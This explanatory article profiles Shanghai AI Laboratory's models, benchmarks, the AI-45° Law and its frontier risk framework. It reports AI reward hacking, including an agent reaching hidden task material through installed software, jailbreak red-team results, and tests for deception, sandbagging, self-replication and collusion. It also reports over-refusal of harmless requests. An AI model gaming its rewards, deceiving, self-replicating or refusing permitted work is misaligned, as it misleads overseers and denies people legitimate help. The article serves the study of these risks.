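# Shanghai AI Laboratory: its models, the AI-45° Law and its work on frontier AI risk

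## What is Shanghai AI Laboratory and what does it build?

Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) is a state-backed research institute that opened in 2020. Its director is Zhou Bowen, a computer scientist who spent much of his career at IBM. The laboratory trains AI models and releases most of them for anyone to use, runs a ranking that includes both its own models and other developers', and studies how advanced AI might cause severe harm. Zhou also proposed the "AI-45° Law", the principle that AI safety and AI capability should improve at the same rate.

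Most of the laboratory's models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, and a multimodal model handles images or other data as well as text. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token, so a very large model can run with relatively little computation. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

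### Founding, money and leadership

Gong Zheng, who headed Shanghai's government, unveiled the laboratory at the city's annual World AI Conference in 2020. The city government funds it, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work like that of the US and British AI safety institutes. Some unofficial sources call it a "national lab", which would suggest central government funding, but the survey could not confirm this. The laboratory's stated purpose is to support China's AI industry and produce original AI research. Safety was not its declared focus when the survey appeared, though it had already published several safety tests.

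The laboratory's first director was Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the founder of SenseTime, a large computer vision company. He led the laboratory until his death in late 2023. The tie to SenseTime is awkward abroad because the US government has sanctioned the company for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names two researchers with posts at both places but does not measure the overlap. The two organisations also built models together, and outsiders still confuse them. For example, *商汤InternLM发布最先进的开源多模态推理模型* (2025), a Chinese repost of one of the laboratory's announcements, credits the model to SenseTime in its title.

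Zhou had taken over by mid-2024. After IBM, he ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com, founded a start-up in 2021 and became a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2022. He describes how the laboratory works in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (Fan and Jiang, 2026), an interview for the Shanghai outlet The Paper. He says young researchers in each field choose an academic committee, which decides on research directions, resources and how to judge results. A separate centre gives computing power and staff to risky ideas without requiring a long application. According to Zhou, one doctoral student with such an idea was given a bigger team than some senior researchers have.

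Many of the laboratory's people come from universities. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji universities at the laboratory, testing language models for weaknesses. The paper on its newest model lists five universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences alongside the laboratory.

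### From INTERN to Sage

The laboratory's first big model, INTERN, was for vision. SenseTime, Tsinghua, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai Jiao Tong released it with the laboratory in November 2021, according to *上海人工智能实验室*, a news page about the laboratory on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. INTERN was meant to be a single system that could adapt to many visual tasks with few labelled examples. The laboratory's later models have kept its Chinese name, 书生 (shusheng, "scholar").

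InternLM, the language series, followed in June 2023. The first version had 104 billion parameters and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. The laboratory did not release it, but soon released versions with 7 and 20 billion parameters, free for research and, on application, for commercial use. InternLM2 (early 2024) came in sizes from 1.8 to 20 billion parameters and was trained on 2 to 2.6 trillion tokens. InternLM2.5 could process up to a million tokens at once. InternLM3, released in January 2025, had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The laboratory said it cost over 75% less to train than models of similar size. It was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly any use.

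The laboratory developed InternVL alongside these. This multimodal series began in December 2023 by joining a 6-billion-parameter image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the language model can process, to a language model. Intern-S1 (July 2025) combined the two lines for scientific work. It has 235 billion parameters for language and 6 billion for vision, and the laboratory trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, over half of them scientific.

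Its much larger successor, Intern-S1-Pro, came out on February 4, 2026. It has a trillion parameters in 512 expert groups, eight of which are active at a time, using about 22 billion parameters. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) repeats the laboratory's description of it as the largest open science model in the world. The next generation is smaller. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a main model of 397 billion parameters, trained partly on images of scientific pages. Ordinary training extracts the text from a paper and loses much of the layout. Here, a frozen encoder turns each page into a sequence of visual features, and the model learns to pick the true next feature from a set of wrong ones. This keeps tables, equations and figures in their original positions.

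By autumn the laboratory was releasing agent models about once a month:

- Atria Dawn Preview (September), with 744 billion parameters, for research and engineering work. Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, a report for China Science Daily, credits it to the laboratory and confirms that developers can download its parameters.
- *Sage-A1.5* (2026) (October), a 35-billion-parameter model for long tasks, with an emphasis on checking its own progress and changing course.
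- Sage S2.1 Flash (November), with 320 billion parameters. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes separate encoders for molecules, proteins, DNA and RNA, which feed the same language model that reads the instructions.

The laboratory trained its early InternLM models from scratch, but several later ones started from other companies' models. Intern-S1 started from Alibaba's Qwen3, and Atria Dawn from GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The small version of Intern-S2-Preview (36 billion parameters, 3 billion active) started from Qwen3.5, according to *Intern-S2-Preview*, vLLM's instructions for running it. A good part of what these later models can do therefore comes from their base models, to which the laboratory added scientific data, encoders and further training.

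How good are they? *Atria Dawn* (2026) has the fullest comparison with Chinese rivals, and it is the developers' own. These are six of its 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks); higher is better:

| Benchmark | Atria Dawn | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (tool use) | 53.8 | 41.7 | 45.9 | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| CyberGym (security) | 86.5 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 73.8 | 84.5 |
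| Workspace-Bench (office files) | 65.0 | 55.7 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 59.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 1583 | 1517 | 1611 | 1722 | 1667 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 50.3 | 54.1 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |

Atria Dawn has the best score among the Chinese models on seven of the 16 benchmarks, mostly in search, tool use and office tasks. It falls behind on software engineering and on work that ends in a professional product. The table leaves out GLM-5.2, the model Atria Dawn started from, so readers can't tell from it how much the extra training added. The closest available comparison is with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's own next version. Atria Dawn scores higher than GLM-5.3 on nine of the 15 benchmarks where both have scores and lower on the other six.

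Sage S2.1 Flash looks stronger still on the benchmarks the two papers share. It scored 90.3 on MLE-bench Lite, a test of machine learning work, against 86.2 for Atria Dawn. On DeepResearch Bench II, which tests research reports, it scored 54.2 against 51.1. If the two teams ran the tests the same way, both scores would also beat every Chinese model in the *Atria Dawn* comparison. Judging by its own measurements, the laboratory seems to be near the front of the Chinese field in agent work, with clear gaps.

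Besides these models, the laboratory makes XTuner, software that developers use to train models, and MinerU, which turns PDFs into clean text. Its WanJuan collection offers open training data. Its researchers have built the Lumina image generators and simulated worlds for training robots. They also led the work on UniAD, a self-driving system whose paper won a best paper award in 2023 at CVPR, the main computer vision conference.

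### How InternLM2 learned from conflicting preferences

A raw language model continues text and needs more training to become a useful assistant. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

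Training an assistant on human preferences has two well-known problems. People's preferences conflict; for example, the most helpful reply to a question about poisons may also be the most dangerous. The assistant may also find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to address both problems, called conditional online RLHF.

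The "conditional" part concerns the conflict. Meta had trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The InternLM2 team trained just one, on up to 2.4 million comparisons, and gave it a different instruction for each kind of request, such as ordinary conversation, code or harmful requests. The same answer can therefore get different scores under different instructions.

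The training formula puts most weight on comparisons the reward model still gets wrong. Suppose it gives the preferred answer a score r₁ and the other r₂. It turns the difference into a probability P that the first answer is better, and the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

−(1 − 2·max(0, P − ½))² · log P

The comparison counts in full if P is one half or less, since the bracket then equals 1, but hardly counts if P is 0.9, since the bracket squared is then 0.04. A further penalty grows steeply as any score nears −5 or 5, which keeps scores on the same scale from one training run to the next.

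"Online" means that the reward model keeps changing while the assistant trains, over three rounds, along two paths:

1. On the fast path, the team looks for tricks. It compares answers from early and late in a round, finds the patterns that have started to win undeserved points, and builds comparisons in which those patterns lose. Between 20 and 100 such pairs were enough to suppress a given trick.
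2. On the slow path, people label fresh answers from the newest versions of the assistant, so that the reward model gets better at judging the kind of answer it now sees. This takes longer, and the labels always lag behind the assistant.

The fast path is an appealing repair because it takes so little work, but someone has to notice the trick first. The conditional instruction is also limited, because when a request is both useful and risky, the choice of instruction already does much to decide which preference takes priority. Part of the conflict has therefore moved from scoring to how requests are sorted.

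Reward hacking persisted when the laboratory moved on to agents, whose rewards come largely from automated tests. The *Intern-S2-Preview* team hides the correct solutions and the scoring tests until the agent has stopped, and wipes the code's history so that the agent can't look up the real fix. It also reduces or reverses the credit for bad steps, such as malformed tool calls, in runs that succeed overall. Even so, the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* team caught an agent reaching material about its task through software that the test set-up had installed. The team now reviews what each agent opened and did, and throws out runs in which the agent cheated.

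### OpenCompass, and a developer that ranks its rivals

OpenCompass, which the laboratory put online in July 2023, consists of software for testing models and public rankings. Most of its benchmarks were written by other people, and most measure ability. In late 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* counted six safety benchmarks in it, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs, and CrowS-Pairs, which checks for social bias. The survey rated OpenCompass as more widely used than FlagEval, the rival platform of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because more than ten times as many people had bookmarked its code on GitHub, which the survey describes as a rough measure. OpenCompass also has an arena where visitors put one question to two models and vote for the better reply.

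OpenCompass scores answers differently depending on the question. For multiple choice, it can compute the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most likely one. For a maths problem, the model writes out its reasoning and a program compares the final answer with the correct one. Neither method works for an essay or a piece of advice, so another model acts as judge, either picking the better of two answers or giving a single answer a mark. The order of the two answers tends to affect the judge's choice, so OpenCompass can run each comparison twice with the order reversed. For a while the usual judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) then introduced the laboratory's own family of judge models.

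The laboratory's models appear in these rankings, and the InternLM2 team used OpenCompass for its own results. This can be a problem even if everyone acts in good faith. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses the benchmarks, the wording of the prompts, the method for extracting final answers from long replies and the judge, and each choice can change a close ranking. A developer that knows the tests well will tend to train for them, even unintentionally. A judge model may also give higher scores to answers in the style it was trained on, which favors related models.

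The code is public, so anyone can rerun the public benchmarks to check the results. The rankings have also used private questions, which stop models from memorising the answers but require outsiders to trust the laboratory. A large gap on a public benchmark is good evidence, much stronger than an Intern model's narrow lead on private questions marked by a judge model that the laboratory made.

### Specialists, generalists and the turn to science

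Zhou's main idea about capability is "specialist-generalist integration" (通专融合). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) defines the goal as an AI that beats human experts in at least one task and keeps its general abilities. The paper presents this as a quicker way to build something valuable than improving every ability at once.

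The difficulty is that training a model hard on one field often makes it worse at others. *Intern-S2-Preview* has two answers. The team trained one copy of the model on reasoning and another on agent work, then had a third copy learn from both: it writes its own attempts, and whichever expert fits the task grades them token by token. The other answer leaves the main model alone. A small "memory" model trained on one field runs beside it, and for each new token the system mixes their two predictions:

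p = (1 − λ)·p(main model) + λ·p(memory)

A small router picks λ, between 0 and 1, for each token, so the memory can contribute a lot on a protein sequence and little on ordinary prose. Attaching a 4-billion-parameter biology memory raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32, a modest gain that required no changes to the main model.

The laboratory most wants to apply this to science. An early product, the weather model FengWu, was a pure specialist. In *FengWu*, Chen, Han, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained it on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. The model treats variables such as temperature, wind and humidity as separate kinds of data, each with its own encoder, and learns how they affect one another. In tests on weather from 2018, it beat Google DeepMind's GraphCast on 80% of 880 measures, and its forecasts stayed useful up to 10.75 days ahead.

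Zhou (2026) set out a newer, wider ambition in a September speech, *AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革*, arguing that research is "the next coding". In Zhou's view, AI got good at programming because code gives quick, clear feedback on whether it runs. In science, by contrast, experiments are slow and expensive, failures are rarely published, and peer review is unreliable (Zhou mentioned papers that one conference rejected and the next gave a prize). If AI could run the whole process from hypothesis to laboratory test, and learn from the failures too, science would provide similar feedback for training.

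Duanyan (端砚, after a prized type of inkstone) is the laboratory's attempt at that loop. It replaced a platform from July 2025. *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台* (Dong and Sun, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, covered the launch on July 17, 2026. Its example is redesigning a protein. Researchers set a goal, several models propose designs, calculations narrow them down, robots test those that remain, and the results go into the next round of designs. A separate reviewer agent checks citations, calculations and results for anything the models have made up. The laboratory is starting with life sciences and materials.

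The evidence for Duanyan so far is thin. Zhou's main example was a project with Wuhan University on making chemicals with electricity, a process with nearly two million combinations of settings. Zhou said the platform cut development time from 5–10 years to one or two. But Duanyan was two months old at the time of the speech, so unless the work began on the earlier version, that figure has to be at least partly a forecast.

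A result in mathematics is much easier to check. In 1995 the French mathematician Étienne Ghys conjectured that a certain kind of chaotic motion, which stretches space in some directions and squeezes it in others, can exist only on spaces with a very regular algebraic structure. Leiphone's *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程* describes how Xu Disheng of Great Bay University, a visiting scholar at the laboratory, and Zhang Jiesong proved the three-dimensional case with Intern-S2 in 2026. The model's first attempt was a 400-page report. Over seven rounds, the mathematicians chose which lines of work to follow, and the model's map of sub-problems grew from 15 to 389. A Peking University team then translated all four main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof passed, after about five days of work and some 550,000 lines of code. Xu had worked on the problem for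 years, and a specialist guiding a general model with scientific training is roughly the combination Zhou has been arguing for.

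## Does the AI-45° Law work as a guide to building safe models?

Zhou proposed the AI-45° Law in a keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2024. According to the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2024), he showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Zhou said that capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was piecemeal and usually came afterwards. Under the law, AI should roughly follow the 45-degree line over the long run, with safety improving as fast as capability, though short-term swings are acceptable. Staying below the line for long leads towards models that are powerful but unsafe. Zhou also warned against staying above it for long, because that would hold back development and industrial use.

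A position paper followed in December. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, marked red lines (catastrophic outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings) on the graph and added a "Causal Ladder" of safety techniques. The name comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder of causation climbs from seeing patterns, to intervening, to imagining what would have happened otherwise. The laboratory's version has three layers:

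- **Approximate alignment:** developers train a model to match human preferences, as RLHF does.
- **Intervenable:** people can reach into the system, find out what causes its behaviour and correct it.
- **Reflectable:** the model examines the likely effects of its own actions, partly by counterfactual reasoning, and holds back before it crosses a boundary.

In 2024 Zhou placed most existing work on the first layer, with some attempts at the second. The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness, based on what people rely on the AI for: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The ladder is more useful to an engineer than the 45° angle because it at least names kinds of technique to work on.

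In his July 2026 interview with Fan and Jiang, Zhou said people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. Each step up needs a safe foothold, so climbers can neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still to stay safe. This changes the advice by making safety a condition for each advance. A developer can apply it by checking whether the next step is safe, without comparing how fast safety and capability are rising.

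It is hard to tell how widely the law has been adopted outside the laboratory. Xinhua Silk Road reports "positive responses" abroad, after talks by Zhou in Venice and by Lu Chaochao, one of the paper's authors, in Singapore. But Xinhua is state media, and the article names nobody abroad who has adopted the idea. The law has become a standard reference inside the laboratory. For example, *R²AI* (2025) plots leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 on the graph, finds their capability scores well above their safety scores, and concludes that safety has fallen behind.

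### What does the angle measure?

That plot can't show whether safety has fallen behind capability, though it may well have. The 2024 paper gives no unit for either axis, so a model that scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety may have taken a harder test for safety than for capability.

The slope has the same problem. The angle of a model's progress is

angle = arctan(safety gain ÷ capability gain)

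The laboratory built a model, SafeWork-R1, to show the law in practice. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports average gains over its base model of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on general tests. Plotted with the same scale on both axes, these gains give an angle of arctan(46.54/13.45), or about 74°. But the angle depends on how the axes are scaled. The same gains give about 60° if safety gains count for half as much, and 45° if they count for a bit under a third as much.

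The angle also depends on which tests are included. SafeWork-R1 gained 25.8 percentage points on four safety tests and 7.7 on five general ones, which gives an angle of about 73°. Leaving out one of the safety tests lowers it to 65°, while adding a general test on which the model got worse raises it to 80°. If the law is taken literally, all three angles are too steep, since Zhou says that staying above 45° for long hurts development.

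Equal rates of improvement may also be the wrong target when safety starts behind. Suppose a model scored 80 for capability and 40 for safety on a scale everyone accepted. If both rise by ten points, the gap is still 40, so safety has to grow faster than capability for the model to reach the 45° line. Even a model on the line could become more dangerous overall. If its rate of harmful answers halves but people use it ten times as much, they get five times as many harmful answers.

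The best reply is that the law was meant to guide effort, not to measure safety. In the keynote, Zhou blamed the imbalance on unequal investment, saying that safety research was less systematic than capability research and had fewer talented people, weaker commercial incentives and less computing power. On this reading, developers should put much more into safety and start at the design stage, which is sensible advice. Whether they follow it could be checked, because staff and computing power, unlike benchmark scores, have common units. But developers still can't use the law to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

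Researchers at the laboratory had worked on both axes before Zhou named the law. *Flames* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used Chinese prompts designed to lure models into giving unfair, unsafe, immoral or illegal answers or leaking private data. Even the best model, an early version of Claude, gave fully harmless answers less than two-thirds of the time. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 21,000 questions into a three-level catalogue of harms, and found that models did much worse when the questions were modified with known attack methods. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation), a training method from 2023, addressed the conflict between goals. It trains a reward model for one goal, such as harmlessness, then trains the assistant on comparisons made for another, such as helpfulness, while adjusting for the first model's scores. A weight sets how much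 each goal counts. Different weights produce a range of models, from the most cautious to the most helpful. These models lie along a curve, where gaining on one goal means losing some of the other. The AI-45° Law depends on pushing the whole curve outwards, so that both can improve.

### How SafeLadder trained SafeWork-R1

SafeWork-R1 was the laboratory's attempt to do that. The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a multimodal model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, and trained it with a four-stage method called SafeLadder:

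1. **Worked examples.** The model learns from long, step-by-step solutions, many of them written by stronger models. For picture problems, the team first turns the key visual details into text so that a text-only model can solve them. Programs and other models check the answers, and the team discards the bad ones.
2. **Reinforcement learning on several goals.** The model first trains on general ability, then on safety, values and general ability together. The team had noticed that models tend to forget safety training when harder material follows it. It also expected a better reasoner to spot risks in complicated requests.
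3. **Shorter reasoning.** Reasoning models often write harmful material while thinking, even if the final answer is safe. For each general question, the team samples several answers, splits them into a longer and a shorter half, and shifts some of the reward from the longer half to the shorter.
4. **Search with stated confidence.** The model learns to search the web, read pages and state how sure it is. Training rewards correct answers but sets a target of 0.9 for reliability, meaning how well the model's confidence matches its correctness. When reliability falls short, its weight in the training goes up automatically.

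The reward in the second stage has four parts:

R = w₁·R(visual focus) + w₂·R(helpful) + w₃·R(format) + w₄·R(task)

The first part rewards attention to the relevant areas of an image. The second rewards helpful answers to harmless requests and careful answers to risky ones, and the third rewards reasoning set out before the answer. The fourth depends on the task and covers safety, values, factual accuracy and following instructions. The team kept the weights (w₁ to w₄) similar so that no part would dominate. But because the parts are added together, an answer can make up for a low safety score with higher scores elsewhere. The reliability target in the fourth stage is stricter, since its weight keeps growing until the model meets it.

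Rules can check a maths answer, but assessing safety and values takes judgement, so the team trained three verifiers. The safety verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained mainly on 45,000 examples with images. People had sorted the answers into six classes, including "unnecessary refusal", so a model should not score well by refusing everything. The value verifier was trained on 80,000 examples covering more than 70 kinds of moral situation. It judges an answer good or bad, and its score is the probability it assigns to the word "good". The knowledge verifier is meant to detect lucky guesses. In its training, a correct answer counts as a bad example if the model answers differently when asked the same question again.

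### SafeWork-R1's scores, and who measured them

The team compared SafeWork-R1 with its base model and with rivals from 2025. The first five tests below cover safety and values and the last five general ability. All figures are percentages, and higher is better:

| Test | SafeWork-R1 | Base model | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful requests with images) | 92.0 | 70.4 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
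| MSSBench (risks that depend on the situation) | 74.8 | 53.8 | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| SIUO (harmless parts, risky together) | 90.5 | 38.2 | 92.9 | 62.8 | 76.7 |
| XSTest (answering harmless requests) | 99.2 | 91.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Flames (values, in Chinese) | 65.3 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 16.8 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 70.9 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 82.0 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 76.1 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 83.0 |
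| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 59.9 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 68.5 | 81.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.6 | 50.5 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 86.9 |
| GAOKAO-MM (Chinese entrance exam) | 78.2 | 73.1 | 60.2 | 73.7 | 87.2 |

SafeWork-R1 beats its base model on every row of the table, and most of its safety gains are large. It is less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. The table leaves out IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where its score fell from 86.3 to 74.9. The team describes this as no significant drop, but the 11.4-point fall is larger than the average gain on the five general tests, so the claim that safety came without any loss of general ability is too strong.

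The search training raised accuracy across four sets of research questions from 26% to 43%, and cut the share of answers that were confident and wrong from 43% to 8%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but 46% of its answers were confident and wrong.

The team also ran red-team tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. SafeWork-R1 gave harmless replies to 95.4% of single-message attacks, compared with 79.4% for the base model and 95.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For attacks spread over a conversation, the figures were 90.2%, 60.6% and 81.0%. The laboratory's own safety verifier scored the replies. It had also supplied rewards during training, so SafeWork-R1 had in effect been trained to score well on this test. When the team read some of the conversations, it found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful. SafeWork-R1's lead over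 Claude in conversations may be real, but its size is uncertain.

In the human evaluation, 243 people each talked with five models in random order, for at least five turns per model, and 237 of the records were usable. The team reports that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to the leading models and sometimes better at pointing out risks. It also reports that SafeWork-R1 never deceived anyone, while the other models occasionally did. Part of this evaluation used software that classifies wording, which is weak evidence about deception because a false answer can be worded soberly.

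Teng Yan and Wang Yixu, who worked on SafeWork-R1, also helped write the Flames benchmark, and Yang Chao worked on both the model and MM-SafetyBench. The team also built the safety verifier's training data around 10 main categories of risk and 400 subcategories, chosen to be consistent with the evaluation benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily mean that test questions leaked into training, but it makes high scores easier to get than they would be on unfamiliar kinds of risk. The Flames results deserve the most caution because the model was trained with a value verifier unusually well matched to that test. The verifier judged Flames answers correctly 95% of the time, against 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 21-point gain on MSSBench is better evidence because outside researchers created that benchmark.

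SafeLadder also worked on other base models. A version built on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another safety test, down from 21.8%. Its score on a competition maths test rose by 7.1 points, while its scores on GPQA Diamond and an easier maths test fell by 1.0 and 1.4 points. By the laboratory's own measurements, the method makes models safer, usually with gains in general ability.

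### What does safety training cost by itself?

Those results don't show whether safety training helped or harmed general ability. SafeLadder trains models for both, and the team reports no run with the general training alone. The better general scores could have come entirely from the worked examples and the general part of the reinforcement learning. One experiment does support a link between the two goals, since models trained to reason more briefly did better on safety and values than models trained without that objective. But that experiment didn't test how safety training affects general ability.

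The laboratory's next safety model offers a cleaner test. *Safin-1* (2026), from September, describes a model that saves snapshots of its memory as it reads and consults them later. The team froze the finished model and added one more memory, the "Safety State", trained on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 915 harmless ones with helpful replies. Nothing else changed. Average results on five jailbreak tests and four ability tests were:

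| Model size | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 6.65% → 3.84% | 71.61 → 69.86 |
| 35 billion parameters | 5.89% → 2.81% | 82.07 → 78.64 |

On Zhou's graph, both models moved up and to the left, becoming safer but less capable. A standard add-on trained on the same data also reduced general ability, so the new design isn't the only cause. The training set was small, and adding maths and coding practice, which it lacked, might have reduced the loss. Still, SafeWork-R1's safety training most likely reduced its general ability, and its general training more than made up for the loss. That may be good enough for a developer, but it is a weaker claim than saying that safety and capability help each other grow.

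In October, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, tried a rule that needs no angle. In each round, automated attackers look for weaknesses, and the system trains many candidate updates on the attacks that worked. It accepts an update only if

- safety gain > 0
- compliance with harmless requests ≥ the original model's − ε
- instruction following ≥ the original model's − ε

where ε is the loss the developers are willing to tolerate. Comparing each candidate with the original model stops small losses from piling up over many rounds. Each quantity is compared only with its own earlier value, so the lack of a common unit no longer matters. Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, a conversational attack that the training had not used, fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The best outside model tested, GPT-5.6-Luna, stood at 56.69%. The rule protects usefulness while safety improves.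 Zhou's mountain would also require the reverse, a rule that blocks capability updates when they weaken safety.

*Safin-1.5* (2026), also from October, combines this loop with a way to remove dangerous knowledge. The team moves knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks into extra expert groups and deletes those groups before release. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 82.6% to 43.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The deletion also withstands further training much better than a standard unlearning method does, if the developer restores the deleted groups, trains the whole model and removes them again. Outsiders with only the public model could not do that. When the team trained the public version directly, on ordinary data, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 64.0%. This is a serious limit because the laboratory releases most of its models' parameters.

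Safin-1.5 resists attacks far better than Safin-1. X-Teaming succeeded 32.1% of the time, down from 64.8%, and H-CoT, an attack that plants false reasoning in the prompt, succeeded 14% of the time, down from 82%. X-Teaming is the fairer test, because the team used H-CoT questions to choose between versions of the model. But Safin-1.5 fully answered only 86.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, while four outside models answered 98.8% to 100%. Before the final round of safety training, the same model had answered 95.2%. Its IFEval score also fell in that round, from 92.6 to 87.1, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 79.2 to 76.8. The update still passed the gate, so the result depends heavily on how large a loss the developers allow, and they can't use the 45-degree line to set that limit.

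## How does the laboratory judge whether a model is dangerous?

The laboratory sets limits for severe risks in a separate document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The laboratory wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and published it in July 2025. The release coincided with that year's WAIC, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

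The framework is a procedure for managing risk. The laboratory has published two technical reports that apply it to real models, one in July 2025 and one in February 2026. The reports are easy to confuse with the framework because their titles only add "in Practice". The second report, numbered 1.5, updates the tests but keeps the framework's basic categories.

The framework has six stages, according to *Publications*, the project's list of its documents: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Most of these are standard in other industries. In the general process described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), identification means finding the sources of risk and what they could lead to. Evaluation compares the risk with criteria that the organisation has already set, and mitigation reduces it until it is acceptable. Thresholds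 should be set before testing because a developer that has seen its test results can choose a threshold that its model passes.

### Four kinds of risk and three zones

The project's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, groups risks by where the threat comes from:

- **Misuse:** outsiders deliberately use a model to cause harm.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. People may give up oversight gradually, or the systems may actively undermine it.
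- **Accidents:** an operator makes a mistake, or a model misjudges a situation, in critical infrastructure where one failure can set off others.
- **Systemic risks:** AI spreads through a society whose economy and institutions are not ready for it. This can do harm even if no single model is especially dangerous.

The framework then applies the red and yellow lines from the AI-45° graph. A red line is an outcome that the laboratory treats as intolerable, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first of the two test reports, sets out what developers should do in each of the three zones that these lines define. They can release a green-zone model as usual but should keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the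 red zone, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk enough.

The laboratory's own researchers assign the zones in its reports. They have no power over the other companies whose models they test, so for those companies a zone is only advice.

The framework uses E-T-C analysis to decide which scenarios matter, describing each risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. If a criminal group wants to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the group is the threat source. The environment includes where the model runs, which tools and networks it can reach, and whether anyone is watching. The enabling capability is the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish without an expert's help. The red line might be the shutdown itself, and the yellow line might be a model that could carry out most of the attack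 for an unskilled user.

The risk changes if any one of the three factors changes. For example, a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for attacks and close accounts, but a criminal who has downloaded the parameters can run the same model in private and train away its safeguards.

The framework's green zone requires monitoring and its yellow zone requires controlled deployment, but the laboratory can do neither with a downloaded copy of one of its own models. The framework can make little difference to an open-weight model after publication, so the laboratory needs to run the tests before then.

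### The July 2025 tests

The first report covers 18 models that were available by July 10, 2025. They came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 13 of them were open-weight. No model reached the red zone.

| Area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking exercises; carrying out an attack alone | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in biology protocols; hazardous knowledge, and refusal to share it | Yellow possible for most |
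| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow developers' goals while pursuing others | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself, in working order, to another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
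| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud people | No zone |

The team gave no zone for collusion because it counts as a systemic risk, which depends on more than the ability of one model.

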